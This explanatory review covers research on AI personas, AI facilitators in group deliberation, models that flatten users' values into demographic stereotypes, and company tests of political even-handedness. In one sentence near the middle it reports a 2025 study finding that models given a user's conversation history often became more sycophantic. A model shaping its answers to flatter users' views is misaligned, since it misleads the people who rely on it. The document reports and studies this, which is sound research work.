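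The researchers ran a randomised trial with 44 students. Some had the full version with the recordings, while the others saw only the predicted levels of support. Students with the full version rated their understanding of other people higher (5.60 against 4.72). Their drafts also acknowledged other views more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups did not differ significantly on four other self-ratings or in how specific and well justified their drafts were.

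Both groups ended with about the same predicted support, roughly 70% to 75%. One student without the recordings described reaching that level by adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". The recordings seem to have changed how students looked for agreement more than how much they found. No group heard from invented people, so the trial doesn't show whether generated reasons would have worked as well.

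### Small samples and self-reports

A small trial can miss a real effect, and it tends to exaggerate any effect it finds. With 44 people in two equal groups, a difference must reach about 0.61 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were 0.3, the trial would detect it only about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true size. The difference in the students' ratings was 0.82, which could well be too high. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a Google DeepMind trial, recruited 1,465 people to have a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3.

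A larger sample doesn't correct for participants misjudging what happened. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed in groups how to divide real money among charities. They preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because those discussions felt more inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that groups with an AI facilitator shared more information but were no more likely to choose the best option. These studies tested facilitators rather than personas, but delegates who had read about a shopkeeper could similarly feel better informed and still make the same recommendations.

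Self-reports are more useful for finding out what an activity was like. Students in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) said that AI agents voiced minority views without the social pressure a person might feel, which would be hard to learn without asking the students. They also said they heard a wider range of ethical views than a group of only science and engineering students would offer. Researchers could check this second claim by counting the different views in transcripts of groups with and without the agents.

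*EJAI* (2026) compared three versions of a tool in a trial with 15 people preparing for a simulated town hall about data centres. Only one version had stakeholder personas, but that version also pointed out missing data and included a "deliberation matrix", so the trial can't separate the effect of the personas from the effects of those other features.

### Simulated focus groups

Researchers can ask people to choose between two texts without telling them how either was made, which avoids relying on people's own accounts of what helped them. In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) did this with models from 2024, basing each persona on the demographics and political views of a respondent to the American National Election Studies.

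For a solar panel company, ten simulated conservatives described the features they would want, and GPT-4o turned their answers into a 50-word product idea. For a charter school and a homeless shelter, Claude Sonnet wrote a proposal, three simulated liberals criticised it, and Claude Sonnet then revised it. Real people from the intended audience then compared each result with a text the same model had written without personas.

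| Text | Judges | Chose the simulated group's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panel company | 20 conservatives | 88% |
| Charter school | 20 liberal parents | 69% |
| Homeless shelter | 20 liberals | 66% |

Earlier prompts for a solar company that would appeal to conservatives had led a model to produce ideological selling points, such as a founder who was a veteran. The simulated conservatives mostly gave practical details. In this case, detailed personas led to less stereotyped text than the word "conservative" alone.

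The judges' preference is clear, but the personas may not be the reason. Only the revised proposals had been through a round of criticism, so three critics with no persona might have improved them just as much. In the solar test, asking what features people want may simply be a better prompt than asking what would appeal to conservatives.

People can also prefer a text without being better off for it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the method could make harmful messages more persuasive. No later trial of Plurals with human judges seems to have appeared.

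### Assistants that know a user's demographics

An assistant can also be given a short profile of its actual user. In Singh and colleagues' trial, the people who preferred personalised answers had first shown the model their own choices. A demographic profile is easier to collect but contains less information about the individual.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested how models use such a profile. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 questions about values. None of the models was newer than GPT-5.1. Each model answered once with no information about the user, once with a profile and once after a conversation. The profile gave age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

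They measured accuracy as the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own. Their homogenisation rate, which measures flattening in particular, is the share of people for whom

$$\lVert m - c\rVert < \lVert h - c\rVert,$$

where $m$ is the model's set of answers, $h$ the person's own answers and $c$ the median answers of the person's demographic group. Replacing the model with a random member of the same group gives a rate of about 50%. The conversation figures below are averages over two topics.

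| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
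| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and helped most where the model had done worst without one. Six of the seven had homogenisation rates above 50%, including Qwen2.5 7B, which was less accurate with a profile. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, the rates of the five models that had improved were significantly lower for all six facts in the profile, so those models' answers depended on the person's actual group.

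A high rate is not necessarily a mistake, because a model that knows six facts about someone can't know how that person differs from others with the same six facts. Its best guess will be close to the group's typical answer. The harm comes when an assistant treats this guess as the user's own view. Five of the models also exaggerated the differences between groups, which is evidence of stereotyping.

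Conversations lowered the homogenisation rate for every model, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that dialogue partly counteracts stereotyping. But accuracy fell for five models compared with the profile and rose for only one. A guess can move away from the group's median without getting closer to the person's own rating. Suppose homeowners' median rating of the car ban is 45 and one homeowner rates it 70. A guess of 50 counts as homogenised and a guess of 10 does not, although 10 is three times as far from the homeowner's real rating.

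Simple mistakes can have the same effect. After one conversation, Llama 3.1 8B explained that a Serbian clerk had no confidence at all in elections, but then selected the option for "a great deal" of confidence.

The conversations were synthetic. GPT-5 played the user, working from the person's profile and asking for advice about careers or investments. It invented any detail it added, so the conversation couldn't reveal what the real person valued. The prompts also differed, since only the one for conversations told the model to adopt the user's perspective.

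Zhong and colleagues then tested four models with 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of them gave answers significantly further from the group's typical ones than when they were given a profile. This supports the claim that real dialogue reduces flattening, but the test did not measure whether the answers suited the individual users.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a user's real conversation history to the prompt often made models more sycophantic. In the study, people rated how closely explanations of political topics, which models wrote with and without that history, reflected their own views.

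### What AI companies have published

Researchers at Meta collected training data with a method close to opinion-first generation, but had real people do the matching. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) first showed that ordinary sampling produced too little diversity. When the researchers sampled four answers to the same everyday request, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Prompting for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

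People in five countries then compared answers generated this way, producing 233,319 comparisons, so a model did not have to guess who would want a religious answer to a question about grief. An answer that caricatured religious people could still count as traditional in the coverage figures, but religious participants could at least reject it.

In Google DeepMind's work on personas for stress-testing, Paglieri and colleagues found that simply asking a model for diverse personas usually produces a population clustered around stereotypical responses.

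Other companies write prompts from different political viewpoints to test whether their assistants are even-handed. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the answers to both prompts were equally helpful, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. Anthropic runs such tests before each model launch. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

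OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged", and GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias.

Neither company describes checking these prompts for stereotypes, or asking liberals and conservatives whether they would ask such questions. OpenAI's charged conservative prompts include a question about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. OpenAI deliberately includes hard cases like this alongside calmer prompts. But if a test's prompts for one side were mostly caricatures, a high score would be weak evidence of how the assistant treats that side's ordinary supporters.

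Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Anthropic's grader agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. This shows that the grading is consistent, but not that either side would recognise its views in the answers.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined whether the company's chatbot answers users differently based on their first names in ways that perpetuate harmful stereotypes. It tested the assistant's answers, so it would not detect a test prompt that portrays its user as a stereotype.

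The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes surveying people on each side of an issue and measuring how many think an answer represents their view fairly. Companies could test their prompts similarly by showing conservatives the conservative versions and asking whether they would ever phrase the question that way.
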